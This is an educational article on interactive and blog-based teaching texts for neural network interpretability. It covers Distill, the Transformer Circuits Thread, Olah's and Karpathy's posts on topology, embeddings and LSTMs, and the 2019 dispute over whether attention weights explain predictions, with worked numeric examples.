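# Distill and Interactive Articles as Teaching Texts for Neural Network Interpretability

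## What interactive articles are and what a reader needs to follow them

A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from a large set of numbers that a training procedure has adjusted, rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Interpretability is the study of what a trained network computes internally, in terms a person can check. Many newcomers learn the field from a small set of web articles with interactive diagrams before, or instead of, reading a textbook.

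Most of these articles appeared in two publications. Chris Olah and Shan Carter of Google Brain launched Distill, an online machine learning journal, in March 2017, and it went on hiatus in 2021. Michael Nielsen, a member of its steering committee, announced it in Nielsen (2017), *Distill*, as a medium in which people could work directly with machine learning models. The *Transformer Circuits Thread* is a website where the AI company Anthropic has, since December 2021, published its research on transformers, the type of network behind ChatGPT, Gemini and similar systems. Anthropic says the project aims to reverse engineer these models "into human-understandable computer programs" and that a series of Distill articles inspired it.

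### A network small enough to work by hand

Readers need some vocabulary to follow the articles, and a made-up network that detects edges in a two-pixel image can introduce most of it. The input is two brightness values, left and right, from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The network has to answer "edge" if the pixels differ and "flat" if they are alike.

A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a number, called a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple function. One common function, the ReLU, turns negative sums into zero and leaves other sums unchanged. For example, a network might have two neurons that each take the same two pixels as input. Neuron A has a weight of 1 on the left pixel and −1 on the right, and neuron B has the reverse. If the left pixel is bright (0.9) and the right one is dark (0.1), A computes 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and B computes 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8, which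 the ReLU turns into 0. These outputs, 0.8 and 0, are the neurons' activations. Neurons that work side by side on the same inputs form a layer, and a deep network stacks many layers, each taking the previous layer's activations as its inputs.

The last layer produces one score, called a logit, for each possible answer. In this example, the "edge" logit is 2 × A + 2 × B, which comes to 1.6, and the "flat" logit is always 1. Softmax converts logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their total. Here e^1.6 is 4.95 and e^1 is 2.72, so "edge" gets 4.95 / 7.67, or 65%, and "flat" gets 35%. With two equal pixels, both activations are 0, so the "edge" logit drops to 0 and "flat" gets 73%.

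The probability of an answer can change while its logit stays the same. If the "flat" logit fell from 1 to 0, the probability of "edge" would rise from 65% to 83%, although the evidence for an edge had not changed. Anyone who asks what makes a network favour an answer has to choose whether to study the logit or the probability.

A real network gets its weights from training instead of having them set by hand. Training starts from random weights and runs through examples with known answers. A loss function scores each attempt, usually as the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct answer, which here is −ln 0.646 = 0.44 (0.646 is the 65% from above with one more digit). The gradient is a list with one entry per weight, and each entry is the rate at which the loss would change if that weight increased. For the weight of 2 that joins neuron A to the "edge" logit,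 the entry is (0.65 − 1) × 0.8 = −0.28. The minus sign means that a larger weight would lower the loss. Gradient descent moves the weight a small step in the direction opposite to its gradient entry. With a step size of 0.5, the weight goes from 2 to 2.14, and if the other weights stay the same, the probability of "edge" rises from 65% to 67%. Training updates every weight at once and repeats the process many times.

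In the Distill article *Why Momentum Really Works*, Gabriel Goh writes the same rule as w_next = w − α∇f(w), where w is the weights, α is the step size and ∇f is the gradient. He then shows how the step size affects the simplest interesting case, a bowl-shaped function. Along a direction where the bowl has curvature λ, each step multiplies the remaining error by 1 − αλ. The error shrinks only if αλ is between 0 and 2. Above 2, each step overshoots by more than the last. His example has three directions, with curvatures 0.01, 0.1 and 1, and a slider for the step size. The best step size is just under 2, but even then 98% of the error along the flattest direction remains after each step, which is why training can be slow.

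Images have more than two pixels, so a convolutional network applies the same small neuron at every position. When neuron A slides along a row of four pixels with values 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1, it gives 0, 0.8 and 0, and the middle value marks where the edge is. The activations from one shared set of weights, across all positions, make up a channel. In the notation of *Feature Visualization*, another Distill article, a single neuron is layer_n[x, y, z], where x and y give the position and z the channel, and the whole channel is layer_n[:, :, z]. Researchers often study channels because a network may contain millions of neurons, too many to look at one by one, as Christoph Molnar explains in his textbook chapter *Learned Features*.

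To follow articles about language models, a reader needs two more ideas, tokens and embeddings. A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In *Transformer Explainer* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2024), for example, "Data visualization empowers" becomes "Data", "visualization", "em" and "powers". The model then replaces each token with an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the token and is learned in training like the model's other weights. A transformer passes these lists through a stack of blocks, in which attention heads move information between tokens and ordinary layers of neurons process the result. The model then produces a logit for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. The program picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

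Cho and colleagues built a web page that runs GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, in the reader's own browser. One of its sliders sets the temperature, a number that divides the logits before softmax. In their example, a low temperature gives the candidate "visualize" a probability of 73% and "create" 16%, while a high temperature gives them 22% and 21%. By moving the slider, a reader can see that temperature, often described as a creativity control, only makes the probabilities more or less even.

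### Why anyone wants to look inside

Suppose training had left the weight from neuron B to the "edge" logit at 0. The network would still give "edge" a probability of 65% on the image with the bright pixel on the left. With the bright pixel on the right, the "edge" logit would be 0 and the probability would fall to 27%, so the network would answer incorrectly. A tester whose images all had the bright pixel on the left would miss this fault, but someone who read the weights would see the zero immediately.

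People concerned with AI safety want interpretability for the same reason, on a larger scale. Tests cover only the inputs that somebody thought to try, and a widely used system will meet others. If people could read the computation itself, they could look for dangerous behaviour before it appeared. *Machine Learning Research Should Be Clear, Dynamic and Vivid*, on Distill's front page, gives a similar reason when it calls for transparency so that people can "understand and safely control" machine learning techniques.

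Two neurons with four input weights are easy to understand, but a modern language model has billions of unlabeled weights. Mechanistic interpretability, the branch that includes the Transformer Circuits Thread, tries to recover the algorithm a network runs from its weights and activations despite this scale. The safety argument is a reason to try, but it doesn't guarantee success.

### Articles that respond to the reader

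An interactive article is a web article whose figures respond to the reader's input, such as hovering, dragging or typing. *Authoring and Publishing Interactive Articles* (Conlen, 2022) describes the medium as narrative text combined with interactive graphics and computational simulations. Much of the thinking behind it goes back to the designer Bret Victor and his March 2011 essay *Explorable Explanations*.

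Victor wanted readers to question an author's assumptions, and he observed that a printed page gives them no way to do so. One of his examples is Proposition 21, a Californian ballot measure that would have added $18 to the annual vehicle registration bill to pay for state parks. In his version, a reader can drag the $18 up or down, or change who pays, and the next paragraph recalculates the parks' budget and the number of visits. Another example is a textbook description of a digital audio filter, which includes a formula for the filter's cutoff frequency. By dragging the controls, a reader can see the actual peak of the response move away from the line that the formula predicts, and discover that the formula is an approximation that works well only at some settings, which the text does not mention.

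Victor required an explorable explanation to still work as ordinary prose, with the author guiding the reader through it, so a widget that leaves people to work things out alone does not count. In a 2024 postscript he complained that the term had come to mean "any article with interactive pictures". He recommended Distill, but wrote that nearly all such articles are pedagogical, while he had meant a written argument that the reader can rebut by inspecting and editing its models. By that standard, few of the articles that newcomers to interpretability read are explorable explanations, although nearly all are interactive articles.

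A figure from Distill shows what the medium can do. t-SNE is an algorithm that draws data with hundreds of dimensions, such as the activations of a whole layer, as a flat map of dots. It has a setting called perplexity, which is roughly a guess at how many close neighbours each point has. Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson (2016), in *How to Use t-SNE Effectively*, let the reader run the algorithm in the browser. Take their case of 500 points drawn at random in 100 dimensions, a cloud with no structure to find:

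1. The reader sets the perplexity to 2 and starts the algorithm. The dots move while a counter shows the steps, and they settle into tight clumps.
2. The reader raises the perplexity to 30 and runs it again. The clumps are gone, and the dots spread out almost evenly.
3. Since the data are the same in both runs, the clumps must have come from the setting.

Someone who saw only the plot at perplexity 2 would probably have reported clusters. Print can teach much the same lesson with a row of still plots at several perplexities, and the article contains such rows. The interactive version also lets readers try values missing from the still plots and watch the plot change as the algorithm runs. The article's two-cluster example passes through pinched, line-like shapes in its early steps, so a reader who has watched this knows what a plot looks like when the algorithm is stopped too soon. The documentation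 of scikit-learn, a standard Python library for machine learning, refers users to the article for its interactive plots (scikit-learn's *t-SNE* example page).

The evidence that readers learn more from interactive articles is mixed. Cho and colleagues measured an advantage for their tool over a blog post and a video, but in *Why Change My Design*, Lo, Cao and colleagues (2023) found no significant difference between explorable explanations and other ways of explaining misleading charts.

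### Three jobs an article can do

When Nielsen announced Distill, he wrote that it would publish both original research and expository articles, and he hoped that its articles might one day be a medium for doing exploratory research. These three purposes, reporting a result, explaining a known idea, and giving the reader a tool for investigation, call for different kinds of scrutiny.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) report what they believe happens inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's models, when it handles particular prompts. Their claims were new, so other researchers have to help check whether they are true. Goh's article on momentum mostly explains mathematics that was already in the literature, and it succeeds if readers understand it correctly.

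TensorFlow Playground is an instrument, which Smilkov, Carter and colleagues (2017) describe in *Direct-Manipulation Visualization of Deep Networks* as a small network that trains in the browser on one of several synthetic data sets. The user chooses the number of layers and neurons, the activation function and the learning rate (another name for the step size), then starts training. The colour and thickness of the curves between neurons show the weights. A heatmap inside each neuron's box shows its activation for every possible input, so the user can watch simple dividing lines in the early layers combine into complicated regions in later ones. In one of their examples, the network fails completely at the maximum learning rate, which fits Goh's analysis of overshooting steps. An instrument is useful when people find things with it that its makers did not put there, and Smilkov and colleagues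 mention a Reddit thread where users competed to find settings that could separate two interleaved spirals. They leave open whether small "research playgrounds" could yield insights for researchers as well as students.

Writers disagree about how much freedom the reader should have. Cho and colleagues fault interactive articles for keeping readers on a predefined storyline, where they cannot freely change the inputs, while Victor objects to sandboxes with no author to guide the reader. The two positions are closer in practice, because Cho and colleagues also include a guided, step-by-step text card in their own tool.

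An article can serve more than one of these purposes, and readers can use it for one its authors did not intend. Research articles from Distill and Anthropic, for example, also serve as teaching texts. One drawback is that newcomers take in the vocabulary and pictures together with the claims, and a well-made diagram looks equally convincing whether or not its claim has been replicated. The articles are also harder to read than their polish suggests. Cho and colleagues class Anthropic's interactive articles among the tools for expert analysis because they often demand a deep background in machine learning.

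## Blog posts that taught LSTMs and learned representations, 2014 to 2016

In the three years before Distill, Olah and Andrej Karpathy, then at Stanford, explained neural networks on their own blogs. Few of these posts were interactive, since most of their figures were static images or animations. But like Distill's later articles, they showed what a network computes internally, and people still link to them and teach from them.

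### Layers that bend space

Olah's *Neural Networks, Manifolds, and Topology* (2014) starts with two curves on a plane and a network that must tell which curve a point belongs to. If a layer has two neurons, their activations can serve as coordinates, so a plot can show where each data point lands after that layer. Olah calls the data in this new position a representation. The network's last step only draws a straight line, so the earlier layers have to move the points until a line can separate the two classes. One animation shows four hidden layers (layers between input and output) pulling apart two slightly tangled spirals.

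A layer in his examples computes tanh(Wx + b). It multiplies the point x by the weight matrix W, shifts the result by b, and applies tanh, which squeezes each coordinate into the range −1 to 1. If W is invertible, each step is continuous and has a continuous inverse, so the layer is a homeomorphism. It can stretch and bend the plane, but it can't tear it, fold it or glue two points together. A stack of such layers is also a homeomorphism.

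Olah applies this to a disc, A, of all points less than 1/3 from the centre, and a ring, B, of all points between 2/3 and 1 from it. He claims that no network can classify them perfectly without a layer of at least three hidden units, however deep it is. The proof has two cases:

1. Every W is invertible. The ring then still surrounds the disc in the last layer. If a straight line has the whole ring on one side, everything inside the ring is on that side too, including the disc, so no line separates them.
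2. Some W is not invertible. That layer flattens the plane onto a line or a single point. A line drawn through any point of the disc, in the direction of the flattening, must cross the ring. The layer therefore sends a disc point and a ring point to the same place, and no later layer can tell them apart.

A third unit solves the problem. Suppose three units have weights of length 1 that point in directions 120 degrees apart, each with b = 1, and the network adds up their outputs. At the centre of the disc each unit gives tanh(1) = 0.76, for a total of 2.28. The total falls in every direction, to about 2.23 at the edge of the disc and to 2.10 or less in the ring, so a cut-off at 2.15 classifies every point correctly. The three outputs map the plane onto a dome in three dimensions, where a flat cut can separate the disc at the top from the ring below.

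### How far the argument reaches

Olah's two-unit network still reached 80% accuracy on the disc and ring. A network can stretch the tangled parts very thin and classify most points correctly without solving the problem. He suspected that this was a dead end for training, but admitted that anyone who only wants good classification might not care. The theorem is also about whole regions, while a data set is a finite set of points, and bending alone can in principle move any finite set of points in the plane into any other arrangement. So topology does not rule out a perfect score on 1,000 samples from the disc and ring, although training may not find the right bend.

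The proof also leaves out ReLU, which turns every negative number into zero and so maps different points to the same one. The picture of a layer that only bends space is therefore wrong for ReLU networks, but the conclusion about two-unit layers still holds. Softplus, a smooth function that the proof covers, can approximate ReLU as closely as one likes. If a ReLU network separated the two sets with any margin, a softplus network could too, which the proof rules out.

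Width matters more in practice. Olah notes that wider layers would make his puzzles easy, and he cites a result that any n-dimensional shape can be untangled in 2n + 2 dimensions. By that rule, 22 dimensions would be enough for images that varied in only ten independent ways, and the layers of image networks often have hundreds. This example assumes the *manifold hypothesis*, the idea that natural data such as photographs lies on low-dimensional surfaces within the space of possible inputs. Olah thinks it unlikely that cat pictures completely surround dog pictures, but he finds subtler tangles plausible.

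Naitzat, Zhitnikov and Lim (2020), in *Topology of deep neural networks*, counted the separate pieces and holes in each class of data after each layer of trained networks. The networks had perfect training accuracy and an error of about 0.01% on new data. Each class ended up as one piece without holes. The counts fell faster with ReLU than with tanh, and deep networks spread the change over their layers, while shallow ones changed the data mostly in their final layers. This supports Olah's general idea that layers simplify the shape of the data, although his theorem does not cover the ReLU networks, which simplified it fastest.

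*Deep Learning Is Applied Topology* (2025) is based on Olah's post. In an online discussion of the article in May 2025, Olah wrote that he had tried hard to use topology to understand networks but had made little progress. He said he had made more progress with the ideas that features correspond to directions in a network and that connected features form circuits.

### Words as points

In July 2014 Olah published *Deep Learning, NLP, and Representations*, which applies the idea of a representation to words in natural language processing (NLP). He begins with the known result that one hidden layer with enough neurons can act as a lookup table. Each possible input gets its own neuron, which fires only for that input, and the weight from that neuron to the output stores the answer. A lookup table has no answer for inputs it doesn't contain, so this result can't explain why networks do well on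 new data. Olah attributes this to the representations they learn.

In one of the methods Olah describes for learning word embeddings, a network is given five-word stretches of text, half of which have had a word replaced at random, and is trained to detect the altered ones. For example, it should accept "the dog ran home fast" and reject "the dog seven home fast." If "cat" and "dog" have nearly the same embedding, what the network learns from sentences about dogs also applies to cats, even in sentences that were not in its training data. Training therefore gives words with similar uses similar embeddings.

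Olah treats the analogies in word embeddings as a by-product, since the network isn't trained to produce them. The step from "man" to "woman" is roughly the same as the step from "king" to "queen", so one can try to solve analogies by arithmetic. Suppose embeddings had only two numbers, with man at (1, 1), woman at (1, 2), king at (5, 1) and queen at (6, 3). King − man + woman gives (5, 2). The nearest word to that point is "king", at a distance of 1, and "queen" comes second, at 1.41. The answer should be "queen" if one excludes the words in the question, a detail that popular accounts often skip but *Rotate King to get Queen* (2019) includes. The same paper reports that rotating the vectors can represent such relationships as well as adding a difference does, so the arithmetic is not the only structure that fits the data.

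Olah was mainly interested in shared representations, which place two kinds of data in one space. For example, training can pull known translations of English and Chinese words together. Unlabeled translations then also end up near each other, which makes sense if the two languages' maps have similar shapes. The same method works for pictures and words. A network can learn to place a photograph of a cat near the word "cat", and it tends to place pictures of a kind of object missing from training near related words rather than at random. In a Chinese summary, *【阅读笔记】Deep Learning, NLP, and Representations* (the bracketed characters mean "reading notes"), the blogger ZH奶酪 singled out these two applications and the lookup table, and found the post easy to follow.

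*More Distributed Vectors* (2014), a blog post from the same month, praised Olah's explanation but objected that it tied word vectors to deep learning, when simpler networks trained faster, could use more text and often did better. The objection is historically fair, but it does little to weaken the explanation, which depends on what the vectors contain, not on how many layers produced them.

### The LSTM, one step at a time

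A recurrent neural network processes a sequence one item at a time and keeps a list of numbers, the hidden state h, as its memory. The basic version computes h_t = tanh(W_hh h_{t−1} + W_xh x_t), where x_t is the current input and h_{t−1} is the previous state. An earlier item's influence on the hidden state fades over time. If each step passes on 90% of that influence, only 0.003% is left after 100 steps. *Understanding LSTM Networks* (Olah, 2015) gives the example of a text that mentions growing up in France and much later says "I speak fluent", where the next word depends on the earlier mention of France.

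Hochreiter and Schmidhuber introduced the long short-term memory (LSTM) network in 1997 to address this problem. It adds a second memory, the cell state C, and three gates that control it. Each gate is a layer that ends in the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z), so its output is between 0 (let nothing through) and 1 (let everything through).

A cell that remembers whether the text is inside quotation marks shows how the parts work together. In this example, its state C is near 1 inside a quotation and near −1 outside, and it starts at −0.9. The forget gate's sum is normally 4, and either quotation mark subtracts 8 from it. The input gate's sum is normally −4, and either mark adds 8 to it. An opening mark adds 2 to the candidate value's sum, and a closing mark subtracts 2. The output gate's sum is always 2, and the weights on h_{t−1} are zero to keep the sums short.

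| Equation | Purpose | Opening quotation mark | Next letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| f_t = σ(W_f·[h_{t−1}, x_t] + b_f) | Forget gate: share of the old cell state to keep | σ(−4) = 0.018 | σ(4) = 0.982 |
| i_t = σ(W_i·[h_{t−1}, x_t] + b_i) | Input gate: share of the candidate to add | σ(4) = 0.982 | σ(−4) = 0.018 |
| C̃_t = tanh(W_C·[h_{t−1}, x_t] + b_C) | Candidate value | tanh(2) = 0.964 | tanh(0) = 0 |
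| C_t = f_t × C_{t−1} + i_t × C̃_t | New cell state | −0.016 + 0.947 = 0.93 | 0.982 × 0.93 = 0.91 |
| o_t = σ(W_o·[h_{t−1}, x_t] + b_o) | Output gate: share of the cell state to reveal | σ(2) = 0.88 | σ(2) = 0.88 |
| h_t = o_t × tanh(C_t) | New hidden state | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The square brackets mean that the two lists are joined end to end. At the quotation mark, the cell replaces its old value with the new one, and at the next letter it keeps nearly all of that value.

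The equations specify everything an LSTM computes, and a paper Karpathy co-wrote in the same year fits them into three lines by using a single large matrix. But they don't show at a glance how information moves through the network. Olah draws the LSTM as a row of identical boxes, one per time step, and returns to this drawing at each stage of the explanation. Yellow boxes stand for learned layers and pink circles for simple arithmetic such as addition. Lines that merge mean joined lists, and lines that fork mean copies. The cell state, C, is a straight line along the top that passes through only one multiplication and one addition per step. A reader could work out from the fourth equation that no weight matrix multiplies C, but this is easier to see in the drawing. The drawing also clearly shows that all three gates and the candidate take the same two inputs.

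Olah compares the cell state to a conveyor belt on which information can easily travel unchanged. Over long spans, this requires a forget gate very close to 1. In the example, a gate of 0.982 would keep only about 1.5% of the cell's value after 230 letters, whereas a gate of σ(8) = 0.9997 would keep 93%. The drawing also leaves out training, where the cell state matters most. The gradient that flows back along the cell state passes through the addition unchanged, and only the forget gate shrinks it.

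### Reading single cells

Karpathy (2015), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained LSTMs to predict text one character at a time. He explained the task with the word "hello". The first "l" is followed by another "l" and the second by "o", so the network can't rely on the current character alone and has to use its state. One trained network produced imitation Shakespeare with speakers' names and verse, and others produced Wikipedia markup and C code that looked right but probably would not compile. He also showed samples from a network at different stages of training on *War and Peace*. After 100 iterations it produced jumbles with spaces, after 500 it could spell short words such as "we" and "His", and by about 2,000 it produced properly spelled words, names and quotations.

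To see what a single cell responded to, Karpathy ran text through the network, coloured each character by the cell's activation at that point and looked for patterns. In Wikipedia text, one cell was on inside web addresses and off outside them. Another changed steadily from the start to the end of a link in double square brackets. His post also shows a cell that detects quotations, though nobody programmed it to.

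Karpathy estimated that about 5% of cells had learned something interesting and interpretable, which would be about 77 cells in a three-layer network with 512 cells per layer. He gives no rule for what counts as interpretable, so others might arrive at a different share. He calls his conclusions slightly "hand-wavy" because the hidden state spreads information over many cells. The estimate is best read as one researcher's impression, and the more important finding may be that he could not interpret most cells.

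Karpathy, Johnson and Li (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, applied the same colouring to networks trained on *War and Peace* and the Linux kernel source code. One cell tracked line length, with a value that started high after each line break and slowly fell until the next. Some cells were on inside quotations or code comments, and others became more active as the code was indented more deeply. The quotation cell held its value for about 230 characters, although training carried the gradient back through only 100. They suggest that the cell first learned from short quotations and then generalised to longer ones. They don't report what share of cells were readable.

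Colouring text by a cell's activation can't show whether the network as a whole uses long-range information, so "Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks" also compares the LSTM with a 20-gram model, which predicts each character from the previous 20. On *War and Peace* the best LSTM had a lower loss, 1.082 against 1.195, and it did especially well on line breaks, which come about every 70 characters. The paper also tests how well the models predict closing braces in the Linux code, grouped by the distance to the matching opening brace. The LSTM was only slightly better when the gap was under 20 characters. Its lead grew for gaps of up to 60 characters and then slowly shrank.

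These tests make it very likely that something in the network counts characters and keeps track of open brackets, but they don't establish that the coloured cells do this. A cell could follow line length while the network's prediction of line breaks depends on other cells. Switching the cell off and checking whether the predictions get worse would test this, but Karpathy and colleagues do not report such a test.

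They found that when a sentence mentioned "Mary" twice, an LSTM that failed to predict the letters of the first "Mary" would almost always fail on the second in nearly the same way, although the name was already in the text. To address this, they suggested a network that could attend to its recent history.

### What people still read

Transformers have since replaced LSTMs in most language models, but scattered examples suggest that the LSTM posts and the topology post still have an audience. The 2018 tutorial *minimal character based lstm implementation* recommends Olah's LSTM post for its diagrams, and a Northeastern University machine learning course includes copies of *Understanding LSTM Networks* and *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Recurrent Neural Networks* in its notes. *Read this before diving into neural networks*, a post on a forum for online courses, credits the topology post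 with clearing up what layers do. Giles Thomas recalls in *Revisiting Karpathy’s 'The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Recurrent Neural Networks'* (2025) that the wider tech community still felt it was in an AI winter in 2015, and that Karpathy showed how fast things were moving.

These posts are partly out of date. Olah's remark that LSTMs were behind almost all the exciting results with recurrent networks described the field well in 2015, but is now mostly of historical interest. Karpathy wrote his code for Torch 7, which few people use today. The embedding post describes one fixed vector per word, so "bank" has the same vector whether it means a riverbank or a financial institution. By the time The Gradient published *NLP's ImageNet moment has arrived*, pretrained language models, which compute a word's representation from its context, were already challenging that approach. Embeddings are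 still the first step of every transformer, though, and a newcomer can still learn from Olah why similar words end up close together. Karpathy's method of colouring text by one unit's activation also works for transformers, because it needs only a sequence of tokens and a number for each.

Olah and Karpathy also both discussed attention, which became the basis of the models that replaced the LSTM. Olah closed his post by reporting a common opinion among researchers that attention was the next step. It lets a network choose, at every step, what to look at from a larger collection of information. Karpathy called attention the most interesting recent innovation in neural network design. He compared it to a pointer in a computer program that refers to every memory address at once, with a different weight for each, and returns the weighted sum of their contents. In 2017 the first transformer kept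 attention and dropped the recurrence.

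## Attention diagrams and the dispute over what they explain, from 2016

Attention is a weighted average whose weights the network computes for each input. Articles that teach it show the weights as lines between words or shading over them, and readers can easily take the darkest word as the reason for the network's answer. In 2019, three groups of researchers tested this interpretation and disagreed about how well the weights explain the network's answers.

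### Scores, softmax and a weighted sum

An attention step starts from a query, a vector that stands for what the network needs at that point. Every token i has a key vector k_i, which the query is compared with, and a value vector v_i, which holds what the token can pass on. The step has three parts:

1. The score is s_i = q · k_i. This dot product multiplies the matching entries of the two vectors and adds up the results, so it is large when they point the same way.
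2. Softmax turns the scores into attention weights, α_i = e^(s_i) / Σ_j e^(s_j), which are positive and sum to one.
3. The output is the weighted sum Σ_i α_i v_i.

Suppose a classifier reads the three-token review "truly awful film" with the query (1, 2). To keep the sums short, each token's value is a single number that measures evidence for a negative review.

| Token | Key | Score | Weight | Value | Weight × value |
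|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| truly | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.114 | 0.5 | 0.057 |
| awful | (1, 1) | 3 | 0.844 | 2 | 1.688 |
| film | (0, 0) | 0 | 0.042 | 0 | 0 |

The output is 1.745, which the sigmoid function converts to an 85% probability that the review is negative. Here a diagram that shades "awful" would correctly show the cause. Changing the attention weights to 0.05, 0.05 and 0.90, with nearly all the weight on "film", would lower the output to 0.125 and the probability to 53%.

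### What the diagrams show

*Attention and Augmented Recurrent Neural Networks* (Olah and Carter, 2016) explained attention while recurrent networks were still the standard. It appeared in September 2016, six months before Distill's launch, but Distill numbers it as its first article. Gradient descent needs choices that can change by small amounts, and there is no small step from memory address 3 to address 4. So attention uses every option at once, as in Karpathy's comparison with a pointer, and training adjusts the weight of each.

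Olah and Carter show the same technique in four kinds of network. One is the Neural Turing Machine, a recurrent network with a memory bank. It reads from all its memory addresses in this way, and it writes by moving the value at every address part of the way towards the new value. With a weight of 0.844, writing a 1 over a stored 0 leaves 0.844. In adaptive computation time, the options are numbers of processing steps. A neuron gives each step a share of a total of 1, the network stops when the total is nearly used up, and the output combines the results of all the steps in proportion to their shares. The drawback is that the network has to compute every option, however small its weight.

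The article's figures show which inputs go with which outputs. One links the words of a sentence to the words of its translation, another links transcribed text to stretches of audio, and a third shows which part of a photograph has the most weight as a network writes each word of a caption. The text describes the network as focusing on words "as they become relevant", so a reader will probably conclude that a strongly linked word was relevant. The everyday meaning of "attention" encourages the same conclusion, although Denny Britz warns in *Attention and Memory in Deep Learning and NLP* that the mechanism is only "(very) loosely" based on human vision. In translation, a reader who knows both languages can at least check whether the linked words match.

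Jay Alammar's *The Illustrated Transformer* (2018) explains transformers with diagrams, as Olah's LSTM post had done for recurrent networks. It works through self-attention in six steps, with small drawings of the vectors. In self-attention, each token in turn supplies the query. Trained matrices turn each 512-number embedding into a query, a key and a value of 64 numbers each. The remaining steps are the ones described above, except that the network divides the scores by 8, the square root of the key length, before softmax. This evens out the weights, as a higher temperature would, and makes training more stable. The keys in the example above have two numbers each, so the network would divide the scores by 1.41, and the weight on "awful" would fall from 0.84 to 0.73.

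Alammar's best-known picture shows the sentence "The animal didn't cross the street because it was too tired", with a line from "it" to "the animal" in the fifth layer of the network that reads the sentence. The picture can't establish that the model has worked out what the pronoun refers to, though it invites readers to infer this. It shows one of eight heads, and Alammar points out that another head puts most of its weight on "tired" and that all eight drawn together are harder to interpret. By the fifth layer, the vector at the position of "animal" also contains information that earlier layers moved there from other words, so it only loosely represents the word itself. *The Illustrated Transformer* doesn't test whether removing the attention link would change the translation.

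Alammar's own figures are mostly static, but he links to an interactive notebook where readers can examine a trained transformer. BertViz, which Jesse Vig released in 2019, extends that display to BERT, GPT-2 and other models, with any text the reader types. One view draws the lines for the heads in a layer, another shows every head in every layer as a grid of thumbnails, and a third shows the queries and keys behind a single weight. (Transformer Explainer also draws GPT-2's weights for the reader's own text.) BertViz makes it easy to compare heads, which Alammar's single picture doesn't allow. But BERT's base version has 144 heads, and someone who browses them all will probably find a few that seem to follow rules of grammar. Those heads are worth testing to see whether the model's output depends on them.

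### Different weights, same prediction

Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace of Northeastern University began the dispute with *Attention is not Explanation* (2019). They reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and different weights should lead to a different prediction. They trained models on ten data sets for text classification, question answering and judging whether one sentence follows from another. Most of the results come from a bidirectional LSTM (BiLSTM), which reads the text in both directions before a single attention layer averages its hidden states. For comparison, they used convolutional models and a simple "average" model, which processes each word separately.

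For the first check, they ranked the words of each text by attention weight and by gradient, which measures how much a small change to a word would change the output. Kendall's τ compares two rankings by counting the pairs of words that appear in the same order in both and subtracting the pairs that don't, then dividing by the total number of pairs. If attention gives awful > truly > film and the gradient gives awful > film > truly, two pairs agree and one disagrees, so τ is (2 − 1) / 3, or 0.33. A value of 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. The mean τ for the BiLSTMs ranged from −0.02 to 0.49, depending on the data set and class, compared with 0.50 to 0.79 for the average models. Deleting one word at a time and measuring the change in the output gave similarly weak agreement with attention in the BiLSTMs.

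For the second check, Jain and Wallace kept the trained network fixed and changed only the attention weights. They first shuffled the weights at random 100 times per text, and the prediction often barely changed, even when one word had held most of the weight. They then searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while keeping the prediction within 0.01 of its original value (0.05 for question answering). For many texts, they found weights that differed from the originals by nearly the maximum possible amount. In one negative film review, the original weights highlight "waste" and the new ones highlight words such as "was", but the model's output is 0.01 both times.

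The toy review helps explain how this can happen. A BiLSTM's state at "film" has already taken in "truly awful", so the three values might be 1.7, 1.8 and 1.75 instead of 0.5, 2 and 0. The original weights then give a probability of 85.6%, and the weights that favour "film" give 85.2%, because any weighted average of nearly equal numbers comes out nearly the same. In the real data, recognising patients with diabetes from hospital notes was an exception. Changing the weights there did change positive predictions, probably because a few words in the notes are enough to identify the disease.

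At about the same time, Sofia Serrano and Noah Smith tested a weaker claim in *Is Attention Interpretable?* (2019), that the weights rank the vectors entering the attention layer by importance, regardless of how earlier layers had processed the words. They set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to one, and checked whether the classifier's decision changed. In recurrent models that attend to whole sentences, removing the sentence with the highest weight usually had more effect than removing a random one, but it changed the decision in only about 9% to 14% of documents.

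They also removed items one at a time until the decision changed, ordering them either by attention weight or by gradient. In every model with an encoder (a part that mixes information between words before attention), the documents where the gradient order needed fewer removals outnumbered those where the attention order did by at least 1.6 to 1. In models without an encoder, the decision changed after far fewer removals, and the attention order did about as well as the gradient order or better. This fits the toy example and Jain and Wallace's average models, and suggests that much of the trouble comes from the mixing before attention.

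### The reply and its four tests

In *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019), Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter of Georgia Tech found the correlation results convincing but objected to the altered weights. They argued that a trained network can't produce just any weights, because it computes them with parameters learned together with the rest of the model. Jain and Wallace had also searched for altered weights separately for each text. Film reviews in their data average 179 tokens, so the search could adjust 179 numbers to match a single output. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that finding a second explanation doesn't make the first one false.

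They proposed four tests and ran them on LSTM models for six of the original classification tasks, dropping the two news tasks after the first test:

1. *Does the model need attention at all?* They trained versions in which every word always had the same weight. On the two news tasks the F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, hardly changed (0.964 against 0.960 on one of them). On diabetes it fell from 0.775 to 0.706. Weights that the model can do without are poor evidence either way, or in their words, "attention is not explanation if you don't need it".
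2. *How much do weights vary anyway?* They trained eight models that differed only in their random starting point. The weights were stable for short film reviews, but for patients without diabetes they varied a lot from one run to the next, which makes the large differences that Jain and Wallace found there less surprising.
3. *Are the weights useful to another model?* They gave the LSTM's weights to a simpler network that sees each word without its neighbours. On diabetes it scored 0.753 with these weights, 0.699 when it learned its own and 0.404 with equal weights. The order was the same on all four remaining tasks.
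4. *Can a whole model learn different weights?* They trained a second model to match the first one's predictions while moving its weights away, with a loss of the form (difference in predictions) − λ × (difference in weights), where λ sets how much the second part counts. It could do so, but on most tasks not as freely as Jain and Wallace's search. When the simpler network from the third test used these new weights, its score on long film reviews fell from 0.905 to 0.700.

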